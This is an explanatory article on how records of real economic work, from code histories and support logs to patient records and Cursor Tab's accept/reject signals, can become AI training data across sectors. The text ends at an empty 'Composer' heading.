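# Deployment data from the economy and its effect on AI capability

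## What deployment data is and when it can be used

Deployment data are the records produced when an AI system is used in a real economic setting, or when the work it is meant to take over is done there. Examples include customer-support logs, the edits a programmer makes during a day, and the repayment history of a loan. Companies keep these records mostly for billing and audit. AI developers want them because models learn from examples and feedback, and the public internet offers little of either for many kinds of work. However, most records of work are useless for training as they stand because of how developers train models.

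### How developers train a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text or commands. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey for governments, divides training into stages, with pretraining first and post-training after it, though the stages overlap in practice.

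In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. For text, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in a passage, averaged over the collection. This formula does not depend on whether the passage was true or whether the work behind it went well, so records of work can be used in pretraining without being labelled as successes or failures. Programmers' public code has been used this way in bulk.

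Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that operates software through its screens, each training example is a single step, consisting of the instruction, the history so far, the current screen, and the response the model should give, including the action to take. A series of these steps makes a trajectory, which records what the system or person saw and did during one attempt at a task, and what followed. Trajectories are long. The fine-tuning set of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, has 9.01 million samples, and mathematics and multi-step coding make up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of the training tokens. Deployment data can supply good work for the model to imitate. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion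 model to suggest from the start the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud finally left in their files.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without a correct response to copy. The model tries actions, a procedure scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the actions that scored higher. The score is called the reward signal. It may come from people's preferences between answers or, where answers can be checked against facts, from an automatic check such as a program's tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for the code editor Cursor, describes the cycle as picking a problem, having the model make a group of separate attempts at it, and updating the weights according to the quality of the solutions. These attempts are on-policy data, meaning they come from the same version of the model that is being trained. They contain that model's current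 mistakes, unlike a log of somebody else's work.

The attempts also require a practice environment (developers often say "RL environment"), which is a simulated workplace or program where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a system that operates computers. Each task has an instruction, a starting state that the developers can reproduce exactly, and a program that inspects the final state and returns a number between 0 and 1. Because the program checks only the final state, different routes to the same correct result earn the same score, and nobody has to write a reference solution.

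Deployment data can supply the tasks for RL. For example, Cursor's developers built environments to resemble real sessions in their editor. The data can also supply the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) experimented with emoji reactions and requests for a new reply in a chat product, but calls the effective use of such signals an open research question.

### Four sources of data

Developers draw the material for these stages from four sources: public text, commissioned demonstrations, simulation and deployment. For a model that will handle a shop's refunds, public text includes other shops' returns policies, complaint threads and guides to consumer law. For commissioned demonstrations, a developer pays people who know the job to do it while being recorded. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Project Mercury, which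 reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Simulation replaces the customer and the shop's systems with software. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test for customer-service systems, a language model plays the customer and a small database stands in for the shop's own. In deployment, the customers, orders and money are real.

Public text costs almost nothing per page, but the supply of good text is finite. Commissioned work takes skilled people's time. Simulated tasks can be repeated endlessly, but somebody has to build them first. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites an account by the start-up Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to address one observed failure of a model. Deployment records cost little because they are a by-product of work, and they include behaviour that no one would have thought to script. But they are messy,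 and Dong and colleagues describe raw interaction logs as full of trial and error and containing too little information to train on directly.

The sources mix in practice, and a simulation can be built from deployment data. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support system for a customer-referral programme at the company T-Tech. They took 4,270 past conversations, attached snapshots of the customer data, and had the model answer each conversation afresh.

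### Describing a task and recording it

A textbook chapter on financial modelling describes a task. It might advise the reader to keep assumptions apart from calculations and to check that the balance sheet balances. A record of the same task might be a screen recording in which an analyst enters a growth rate, sees that the balance sheet doesn't balance, traces the error to a wrong sign in the depreciation row and corrects it. The finished spreadsheet falls between a description and a record, because it is a product of the work but doesn't show the wrong sign or the search for it. Forethought gives this same example, finished Excel models without the process of building them, to illustrate a gap in training data.

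Reed relies heavily on the distinction between text about work and text that is the work itself. He argues that for most economic tasks, the available text is commentary and advice, so training on it is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Code is his main exception, because the text is the work. He concedes that his claim about what data AI companies lack is partly a guess.

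The T-Tech experiment offers evidence on this point, though only for one narrow job. All the models could search the same written rules, which ran to about 47,000 tokens. An automated judge flagged 68.6% of the text answers from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, for an unsupported statement, a distortion of the evidence or a broken rule. After RL on the past conversations, the same model's rate was 8.6%, so the written rules alone had evidently not been enough for it. But GPT-5.5, a stronger model that had no training on these conversations, had a rate of 17.5%, so a capable model can do much of this job from written descriptions. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire rulebook at once barely helped (17.1%), which suggests that missing rules did not cause its remaining errors. RL also lowered the share of Qwen's outcomes that addressed what the customer wanted, from 89.0% to 71.5%.

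### Quantity, quality and coverage

A developer's data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage, a breakdown that Forethought credits to Herbie Bradley. A developer short on quantity needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as coding tasks at the same level of difficulty. A developer short on quality has examples that teach the right skills but demonstrate them poorly. Filtering out bad examples helps, as does adding step-by-step solutions from experts. Coverage is a problem when the training data contains no examples of a given skill or kind of task. For example, if the data includes nothing on how to operate the machines in a factory, adding more encyclopaedia articles will not fill that gap.

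Sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to acquire a skill, helps with a shortage of data but does much less for gaps in coverage. A model that can learn from a hundred refunds does not need a hundred thousand. But Reed argues that even improvements of several orders of magnitude achieve nothing where there is no relevant data. Forethought accepts that such gaps exist but expects far more efficient learners to need only modest amounts of new data to fill them. This disagreement is one source of the wider dispute over whether AI progress depends on deployment.

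### Five conditions for usable data

A record of real work is fully usable for training when it preserves the steps, the outcome arrives soon, someone can check the outcome and trace it to particular actions, and those who control the record permit its use.

Preserving the steps takes instrumentation, meaning the software, sensors and procedures that record how people do their work and how it turned out. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb that gave 40 support staff an interface for recording feedback while they served customers. They marked which of two suggested replies was better, whether they had used it and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. The pilot produced over 5,000 cases. Reviewers found the notes on missing knowledge consistent 76.5% of the time when staff made them during the conversation,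 compared with 63.9% when staff made them afterwards.

A complete transcript of a conversation can still omit information the worker was looking at. Stoianov and colleagues broke 2,760 replies by human operators into 8,680 factual claims and checked each against the documents and customer data available to the AI system. They could fully verify 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. The operators may well have been right, but a model that imitates them learns to make claims it has no way to check.

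An outcome label is a recorded fact used to check whether an attempt succeeded, such as a passed test or a repaid loan. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, a close match between the check and real quality, and scores that rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. In ordinary work, the check often doesn't closely match real quality. For example, a support conversation that closes without a human operator can look like a success when the customer has given up, so Stoianov and colleagues separately track whether customers make contact again within 48 hours.

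Those 48 hours are a feedback delay, the time between an action and the moment its outcome is known. Some delays are far longer. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that whether an AI can practise a task depends on whether one can reset it, attempt it many times efficiently, and reward the result. Long delays obstruct this kind of practice. The developer may also have replaced the version of the model that acted by the time a result comes in, in which case the data is no longer on-policy.

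Even a prompt and reliable outcome can be hard to learn from if nobody can tell which action caused it. *VICT* (2026) describes a simulated exchange of a keyboard and a thermostat. The customer's preferred keyboard is in the catalogue but out of stock, so the correct action is to use their second choice. A system can fail by not asking for confirmation, choosing the unavailable keyboard, misreading the order of preferences or forgetting one of the items. If the system is scored only at the end, all of these failures receive the same zero.

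Using deployment data also requires permission, which engineering cannot supply. T-Tech reserves some customer records for human operators. Forethought observes that the winning sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data.

Not every stage of training needs all five. Pretraining can use a sequence alone, if its use is lawful. For fine-tuning, an expert's opinion that a demonstration is good can be enough. RL depends most on outcomes that are quick to check, and Wei wrote his list with RL in mind.

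### A refund, from event to training record

*LedgerAgent* (2026) contains a complete trace of a refund. The customer and the shop are simulated, but the steps are those a real support desk would log. The system under test looks up orders, proposes changes, and passes each change through an automatic policy check before it takes effect.

| Step | What the system saw | What it did | What followed |
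|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to return the dearer of two tablets and refund a credit card | Looked up the customer and opened four orders | It found a delivered tablet at $989.70, bought with a gift card |
| 2 | The order and the customer's account | Offered to refund the customer's Mastercard | The customer agreed |
| 3 | The customer's agreement | Submitted a refund to the Mastercard | The policy check blocked it: only the original payment method or an existing gift card may receive a refund |
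| 4 | The reason for the block | Explained the rule | The customer, annoyed, accepted the gift card |
| 5 | The new instruction | Submitted the refund to the gift card | The shop's database changed the order to "return requested" |

This is the trajectory, which still lacks an outcome label. *τ-bench* calculates the reward by multiplying the scores of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first checks whether the final database is identical to the one correct result, and the second checks whether the system's messages gave the customer all the necessary information. The refund above passed both checks and earned 1.0.

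A real shop has no answer key. It would have to build a label from later events, such as the payment going through, an audit finding that the money went to a permitted destination, and the customer not returning with the same complaint. The label has to be chosen carefully. In a companion case from *LedgerAgent*, a customer demands a refund on an uninsured basic-economy air ticket, long after the 24-hour cancellation window has closed. The correct action is to refuse, and the system earned 1.0 for leaving the booking unchanged. A label based on customer satisfaction, or on whether any money moved, would have marked that refusal as a failure.

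Suppose the shop has its label, the customer and the contract both allow training, and the shop has removed the name, postcode and card details. For fine-tuning, each row of the table can become one example in the Xiaomi system's four-part form, with everything up to that point as the input and the action as the response to imitate. Steps 2 and 3 should not be used as targets, because in them the system offered and then attempted a forbidden refund. The final score of 1.0 does not show this, because it covers the whole trajectory, including the mistakes. Only the message from the policy check identifies the faulty action, so a shop that logged only final results would have trained its model to try the Mastercard first.

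For RL, the shop would instead keep the customer's request, the database as it stood before the conversation, and the procedure for scoring the result. It would not need the original steps. The current model attempts the refund many times from the same starting point, with a simulated customer, and learns from these attempts, which are its on-policy data.

### How the conditions multiply

Few jobs are recorded, have a known outcome and can be used for training. In an example with invented figures, a sector completes 1,000,000 jobs in a year, and its firms record the steps of 600,000 (60%). Somebody knows the outcome of 120,000 of the recorded jobs (20%). The firms and their customers permit training on 30,000 of those (25%), or 3% of the year's jobs.

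Because the shares multiply, raising the smallest one to 100% would increase the total most. If the firms recorded every job and the other shares stayed the same, the total would rise to 50,000. Getting permission for every job with a known outcome would instead raise it to 120,000, and knowing the outcome of every recorded job would raise it to 150,000. More cameras and screen recorders may be the easiest thing to buy, but they would add the fewest records in this sector. The calculation leaves out delay and traceability. If each of these halved the remainder (again an invented figure), 7,500 records would be left. In practice, removing noisy records reduces the total further. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues filtered out 34.5% of the examples before training the model that writes replies.

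Whether 30,000 records is a lot depends on the purpose. Stoianov and colleagues managed with 4,270 conversations for a single referral programme. The general-purpose fine-tuning set of *Rufus-Air* is about 300 times as large as 30,000 records, though one of its samples is not quite equivalent to one job in a sector.

Which jobs remain in the data also matters. In the invented sector, simple refunds might close within a day and get their labels, while disputes over damaged goods take weeks, pass between departments and end without a clear result. The 30,000 records would then be almost all simple refunds, and ten times as many records from the same process would still contain hardly any disputes.

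## Which sectors produce usable data

Nearly every sector keeps records, but for different reasons and with different gaps. A bank has to know who owes it money, but a building firm has little reason to film its bricklayers. The table applies the five conditions (preserved steps, a prompt outcome, a reliable check, a traceable cause and permission) to a typical job in each sector. Jobs within a sector vary, so billing work in a hospital, for example, is more like work in an accounting firm than work on a ward.

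| Sector | Already on record | What counts as success | Time to outcome | Who holds the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Every saved change, test results, fault reports | Tests pass and no fault follows | Seconds for tests, months for poor design | Anyone, for open-source code; otherwise the employer | Tests cover only part of quality |
| Customer service | Conversations, changes to orders and accounts | A solved problem, within the rules | Minutes to days | The business and its software supplier | A closed case can hide an unsolved problem |
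| Search, advertising, online retail | Searches, items shown, clicks, sales, returns | A satisfied visitor, or a sale the advert caused | Seconds to weeks | Large platforms and individual shops | Records cover a narrow set of choices |
| Finance and insurance | Applications, payments, trades, claims | A repaid loan, a correctly priced policy | Days to years | Banks, insurers, credit bureaus | Refused applicants have no outcome |
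| Law | Filings, judgments, contracts, drafts | A good ruling or settlement, a contract that holds | Months to years | Courts, law firms, clients | Confidentiality, and few clear verdicts |
| Accounting | Ledgers, invoices, bank statements | Books that match the bank and survive an audit | Seconds to years | The business and its accountants | Wrong entries can still balance |
| Healthcare | Visits, diagnoses, tests, prescriptions, bills | Better health than another treatment would have brought | Hours to decades | Hospitals, insurers, record-software companies | Sicker patients get different treatment |
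| Manufacturing, energy, logistics | Sensor and meter readings, parcel scans | Sound products, steady supply, punctual delivery | Minutes to days, years for wear | Operators and equipment makers | Little on manual work, and few failures |
| Construction | Drawings, permits, invoices, site photographs | A passed inspection, a building that lasts | Weeks to decades | Owners, contractors, subcontractors | Scattered records, hard-to-trace defects |
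| Personal care | Care plans, visit logs, medication charts | The client's safety, comfort and dignity | Minutes to years | Care providers, families, public bodies | Most of the work leaves no record |
| Management | Email, budgets, minutes, plans | Better results than another decision would have brought | Months to years | The employer | No comparison, and few cases |

### Why software leads

Suppose a shop's website adds sales tax twice when it calculates a refund. A customer complains, a programmer finds and fixes the faulty line, and the shop puts the new version online. An AI developer could turn this job into training data with little extra work, because programmers already keep nearly everything the developer would need.

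Programmers store code in a version-control system, usually Git. For each saved change, Git records the altered lines, the author, the time and a short explanation, and anyone with access can restore the code as it was before the change. The history leaves out what the programmer tried between saved versions. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with software tools) fill much of this gap, since their logs list each file they open and each command they run. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions on average, so one session leaves a trajectory of roughly 40 steps.

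Programmers also write tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. For the tax fault, a test might run a refund on a $100 item at 8% tax and check that the result is $108. The old code returns $116 and fails, and the corrected code passes, all in well under a second. The programmer wrote the test to protect the shop, so the AI developer gets an outcome label without paying for one.

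The history and the test together make a practice task. The developer restores the code from before the fix and gives the model the customer's complaint, but hides the fix and its test. After the model tries to solve the problem, the developer runs the hidden test, along with the older tests to check that nothing else broke. The developer can reuse one fix from the shop's history for a thousand attempts.

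The version history also helps programmers find which change caused a fault. They can test the version halfway back, then the one midway through the half that must contain the bad change, and so on. Each test halves the number of possible causes, so finding one bad change among 1,000 takes about ten tests (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A hospital has no comparable way to find which of 1,000 staff decisions led to a patient's decline.

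Programmers work in software, so AI developers can copy a programmer's working environment and let a model attempt tasks there. They can run the copy in a container, which packages a program with the files and settings it needs and can start in seconds on an ordinary server. Developers can run thousands of containers at once and delete them afterwards, and nobody is harmed if a model wipes the database in one. Some copies are incomplete, though. A shop's website, for example, may depend on an outside payment service, which the developers then have to imitate.

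Finally, AI developers are software companies. Their engineers use their own models every day, notice failures immediately, often know what the correct result would have been, and work for the firm that owns the records. Few AI companies run a hospital or a building site where they could learn in the same way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. Anthropic also released better models during those months, and the figures do not separate the effect of staff feedback from other changes.

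Even software records are incomplete. In the Claude Code transcripts, Anthropic looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or the user's confirmation. Among sessions in which software professionals changed code, an AI classifier judged 89% at least partly successful, but only 34% were full successes with hard evidence. The difference includes partial successes and work that ended without proof either way. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. Passing tests don't show whether the next programmer will understand the code or whether it will withstand an attack, and those outcomes can take months to appear.

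### Customer service, search and retail

Customer service meets several of the conditions. Support desks keep transcripts, the customer's account shows what changed, and most cases end within days. It is harder to check whether the problem was solved, because closed cases include customers who gave up. Permission to use the data can also be complicated. Many businesses run their support desks on another company's software, so a single conversation may involve the customer, the business and the software supplier.

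Search engines, advertisers and online shops get more and faster feedback. They log what each visitor saw, clicked and bought, often within seconds. They can also test whether a change to a page affects sales by showing one version to a random half of visitors and another to the rest. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in sales must come from the page or from chance.

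An online shop testing a new page needs many visitors to distinguish a real improvement from chance. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × p(1 − p) / d² people, where p is the share who buy and d is the difference the shop wants to detect. If 2.0% of visitors buy something and the new page might raise that to 2.1%, each group needs about 314,000 people. A large platform can have that many visitors within hours, but a small shop might wait years. Instant feedback therefore mainly helps companies that already have enormous traffic.

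The records also cover a narrow set of choices. They show which headline sold more shoes, but not how someone planned the campaign or negotiated with the shoe factory. And clicks are an imperfect measure of quality, since people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. These data are well suited to training systems that rank and recommend products, but they probably add much less to a general model's ability to do the rest of a marketing department's work.

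### Finance, law and accounting

Banks keep precise records, and the outcome of a loan is often a plain fact such as a missed payment. But a loan can take years to go bad, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those default. The record contains a default rate of 5% for the approved applicants and no outcomes for the other 300. A model trained on it learns to tell good borrowers from bad ones only among people who already looked like good borrowers. The lender could fill this gap by approving some doubtful applicants at random, but more loans would default.

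Insurers have a similar delay. A claims handler may settle a claim for a broken windscreen within a week, but the insurer can't tell whether it charged the right price for liability cover until the claims have come in, which may take years. Trading outcomes arrive almost at once, but they depend so much on luck that one profitable trade is poor evidence of a good decision.

Courts in many countries publish filings and judgments, but the lawyers' advice and drafts behind them remain confidential. Most civil disputes settle before a judgment, often on secret terms, and a contract clause may never be tested because no dispute arises. Lawyers get quicker feedback when a senior colleague corrects a draft, and these corrections would be good fine-tuning data if the firm and the client agreed to their use.

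Accounting is the office work in the table that comes closest to software, because a computer can check some of it instantly. Bookkeepers enter every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. A computer can verify this and also compare the books with the bank statement line by line. Neither check covers judgments such as how to classify an expense. If a bookkeeper enters a laptop under travel costs, the books still balance and the payment still matches the bank statement. The error may go unnoticed until the annual audit or a review by the tax authority, which in the United States generally has three years to question a return.

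### Physical work and management

Factories, power grids and delivery networks already collect a lot of data because they need it to operate. A grid operator can compare its demand forecast with meter readings a day later, and a parcel company knows within days whether a parcel arrived on time. Such data is well suited to training models to predict. Training them to act is harder, because no operator would let a model experiment on a live grid, and a well-run plant produces few of the failures that would be most useful for training. Most of the readings also describe machines rather than what workers do. When a worker clears a jam, the log may show only that the line stopped for four minutes, unless the firm adds cameras or other sensors.

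Construction firms have drawings, permits, invoices and photographs, but these describe the building rather than how workers built it. An inspector may check the work within weeks, but a badly sealed window can take years to leak. By then, the owner may not know whether the designer, the supplier, the fitter or the weather during installation caused the fault. Several firms hold parts of the record, and the next building will have a different design on different ground.

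Personal care produces even less usable data. A care worker might note that she visited at nine and gave the morning tablets, but she is unlikely to write down how she persuaded a confused man to get out of bed, which may have been the hardest part of the visit. Incident reports cover falls that happened but not those she prevented. Recording the visit itself would mean putting a camera or microphone in someone's home, often in the bedroom or bathroom.

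Managers produce plenty of text, including email, budgets and minutes. But much of their reasoning happens in conversation, and the minutes may include only the decision. Outcomes take a long time to appear and have many causes. If a firm reorganises its sales team and sales rise 10% over two years, the cause may be the new structure or a competitor's bankruptcy. The firm can't find out what sales would have been under the old structure. It may also reorganise only once in five years, so even a perfect record would contain very few examples.

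### Healthcare

Medicine is not a leading source of training data, even though hospitals keep some of the most detailed records of any employer. They log visits, diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and bills, usually with a date and often with a time. But other factors matter more than the number of records.

Some medical outcomes are known quickly. A laboratory can return a blood test within an hour, and a hospital knows after 30 days whether a patient has returned to it. It may take ten years to learn whether a cholesterol drug prevented a heart attack, and the patient may change diet, doctor and other medicines in that time.

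A deeper problem is that doctors do not assign treatments at random. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a hospital has a strong drug and a standard one, and gives the strong drug mostly to severe cases.

- With the strong drug, 24 of 80 severe patients die (30%), as does 1 of 20 mild patients (5%).
- With the standard drug, 8 of 20 severe patients die (40%), as do 8 of 80 mild patients (10%).

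The strong drug works better both for patients who are severely ill and for those who are not. Yet 25 of the 100 people who received it died, compared with 16 of the 100 who received the standard drug. A model trained on these records with survival as its reward, but without data on severity, would learn to avoid the better drug. Severity affects both the choice of drug and the chance of death, which statisticians call confounding. They can correct for it if the record includes severity, but a doctor may have judged severity from the patient's appearance without recording it, or described it only in free-text notes.

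Doctors cannot try two treatments on the same patient from the same starting point, the way a software developer can test two fixes on the same version of the code. Clinical trials instead assign treatments to patients at random, as online shops do with versions of a page, but a trial may take years and usually compares only a few treatments. Access to medical data is also restricted, partly by privacy law and partly because hospitals and their suppliers control it.

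### Models trained on patient records

Developers can still pretrain a model on medical records without knowing which treatments worked. The largest efforts use Cosmos, a pool of patient records from hospitals that run software by the American company Epic. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* that Cosmos covers more than 300 million patients and 16.3 billion encounters, such as hospital stays and office visits, from 310 health systems. They kept adults with at least two face-to-face encounters within two years and removed administrative entries, which left 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events.

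Their Comet models process events instead of words. A patient's history becomes a sequence of tokens, such as an age band, the start of an emergency visit, a complaint of chest pain, a diagnosis code, a blood test, the decile of its result, a prescription, and a gap of three to six months. The model learns to predict the next token. To estimate whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, the researchers give the model the history up to discharge and have it generate many possible futures. If 12 of 80 futures contain a new admission within that time, the estimate is 15%.

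Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against models they had trained separately for each task, using up to 5 million patient histories per model. Comet's largest version, with 1 billion weights, generally matched or beat these specialised models without any training on the tasks. For predicting readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, while the best specialised model's was 0.717. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who is readmitted than to a random patient who isn't, so guessing would score 0.5. But Comet did worse than the specialised models at predicting diagnoses such as heart attacks and strokes in patients with high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why.

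Comet estimated patients' risks of 18 selected diseases of the liver, pancreas, joints and related organs in the year before their diagnosis. For most of the diseases, the model gave more than half of the patients at least a 10% risk of the correct diagnosis by its last estimate before the diagnosis entered their record. The record also contains the tests that doctors order when they suspect a disease, so it is unclear whether Comet detected the diseases early or responded to tests ordered by doctors who already suspected them.

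*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 4.3 billion weights. It draws on data from 191 million patients, 49 million of them children, and adds blood pressure, weight, drug doses and recorded deaths. It scored 0.799 on predicting adult readmission, up from its predecessor's 0.772. Its errors in predicting later cholesterol and blood-sugar results were 18% to 46% smaller. The average error in predicting length of hospital stay fell only from 2.85 days to 2.77, and the score for predicting new asthma cases got slightly worse. Because the new model is also larger and represents laboratory results in finer detail, the comparison cannot show which change helped.

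Even this collection has gaps that more patients would not fill. Hospitals consistently record deaths on site but may never hear about a death at home, so a patient who died can look like one who stopped coming. Cosmos also misses care at hospitals outside the network. For medicines, the 2026 model uses orders and patients' own reports, but not records of staff giving the doses. Neither model uses doctors' notes or images.

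Researchers at Epic led both studies and tested the models only on past records, so the results do not establish that a doctor would treat patients better with a model's help. Nagarathnam and colleagues warn that predicting what follows a recorded change of treatment is different from estimating the effect of that change. In the invented hospital above, a model could correctly predict more deaths after the strong drug, and a doctor who avoided the drug for that reason would choose the worse treatment. Most AI developers could not repeat the work, since Epic makes Cosmos data available only to the health systems that contribute to it.

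### Where AI is in use

Use of AI is heavily concentrated in software, at least among Anthropic's customers. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic sorted 998,481 tool calls by field. A tool call is a single action by an AI system, such as running a command or sending a message. The calls came from customers who had connected Claude models to their own programs. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of them, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most.

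Counting actions exaggerates software's share of jobs, because coding takes many steps. If a coding job took 50 actions and every other job took 5 (invented figures), coding could make up half of all actions but only one job in eleven. For training data, the number of actions is arguably more useful, since each can be a step in a trajectory. But Anthropic saw the actions one at a time and could not group them into whole jobs. Claude classified the actions, and some probably came from tests rather than real work.

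Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Customers may be starting with work where they can undo mistakes, which is also the easiest kind to practise. The figure could also be low partly because coding involves many small steps, such as opening a file, that change nothing outside the program.

In the latest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, from June 2026, computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US jobs (Anthropic, 2026). Transport, food service and construction account for a smaller share of use than of employment. In the January edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations.

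Management's share of Claude use depends heavily on whether one counts users or tasks. Managers hold 7% of US jobs and made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in a survey that accompanied the June edition, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. The thin record of management described above could be one reason they gave that answer, but people may also overrate the difficulty of their own jobs. The survey can't settle the question because it covered only Claude users with at least five sessions, and just 12% of respondents were women.

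Good data may not be the reason agents are used so heavily in software. Programmers were the first to build and use these agents at scale, and they could often install one without asking another department. Data and use probably reinforce each other, with better models attracting more programmers, whose sessions then leave more records.

Work from other sectors has started to appear in Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic found that management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software. In one of its examples, a lawyer builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts. The lawyer can run and test the script like any other program, so a small part of legal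 work gets the fast feedback that software does. It is still as hard as before to check whether the lawyer was right to want those clauses.

All of these figures come from one company, whose coding tool attracts programmers. Rival companies' customers may use AI for different work, and the figures leave out firms that use no AI. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey avoids this problem by asking a broad sample of American firms whether they use AI. But a firm where one clerk drafts letters with AI can give the same answer as a firm that has handed its whole support desk over to AI. The survey can show how adoption differs between sectors, but not how much work the AI does or whether anyone keeps a usable record of it.

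## Turning the use of a deployed system into training signal

A firm's use of AI improves a model only if someone records how people respond to the output and turns their responses into something a training procedure can use. The company behind the code editor Cursor has described how it does this for two products, Tab and Composer. Its engineers log what programmers do with the model's output, convert that into a reward, update the weights, test the new version and release it, then repeat the cycle with the data the new version produces. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

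### Cursor Tab

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can display a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers label the suggestions as they work, so the company doesn't have to pay anyone to do it.

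These labels can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the system that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone therefore adds a rejection to the training data.

Cursor wanted the model to show nothing when it was unlikely to guess correctly. In a simplified version of its reward rule, the model receives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is +0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance, so showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when the chance is above 25%. Developers can move this threshold by changing the rewards.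 With +0.5 and −0.5, it would be 50%. The rule that Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

### The policy gradient

The reward rule states which behaviour is better, but the company still needs a way to change the weights. It uses a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the RL term for the model, which determines how likely each action is in each situation. The standard formula is

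∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them. The situation s is the current state of the programmer's code, and the action a is a particular suggestion or no suggestion. π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action, R(s, a) is the reward that follows, and E is the average over the model's own actions. ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest.

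The training procedure calculates the adjustment that would make each action more likely, multiplies it by the reward the action earned, and averages the results. This makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. The formula needs only the reward, so it doesn't require a model of how programmers decide.

Suppose the same kind of situation comes up 100 times and the model shows a suggestion in 50 of them. If users accept 40% of the suggestions, the 20 acceptances add 15 points and the 30 rejections subtract 7.5. The total is +7.5, so training makes the suggestion more likely. If users accept 10%, the 5 acceptances add 3.75 points and the 45 rejections subtract 11.25. The total is −7.5, so training makes the suggestion less likely.

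A single response is weak evidence. At a 40% chance of acceptance, the average reward is 0.15, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.49. Averaging over 1,000 suggestions reduces the typical error to about 0.015, which is small enough to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Tab has enough traffic to do this for common situations, but not necessarily for rare ones.

The formula averages over the current model's actions, so the data must be on-policy. After an update, the existing logs come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more on-policy data. Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step.

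The company reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was almost entirely a reduction in interruptions. In a hypothetical case where programmers had previously accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

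### Composer

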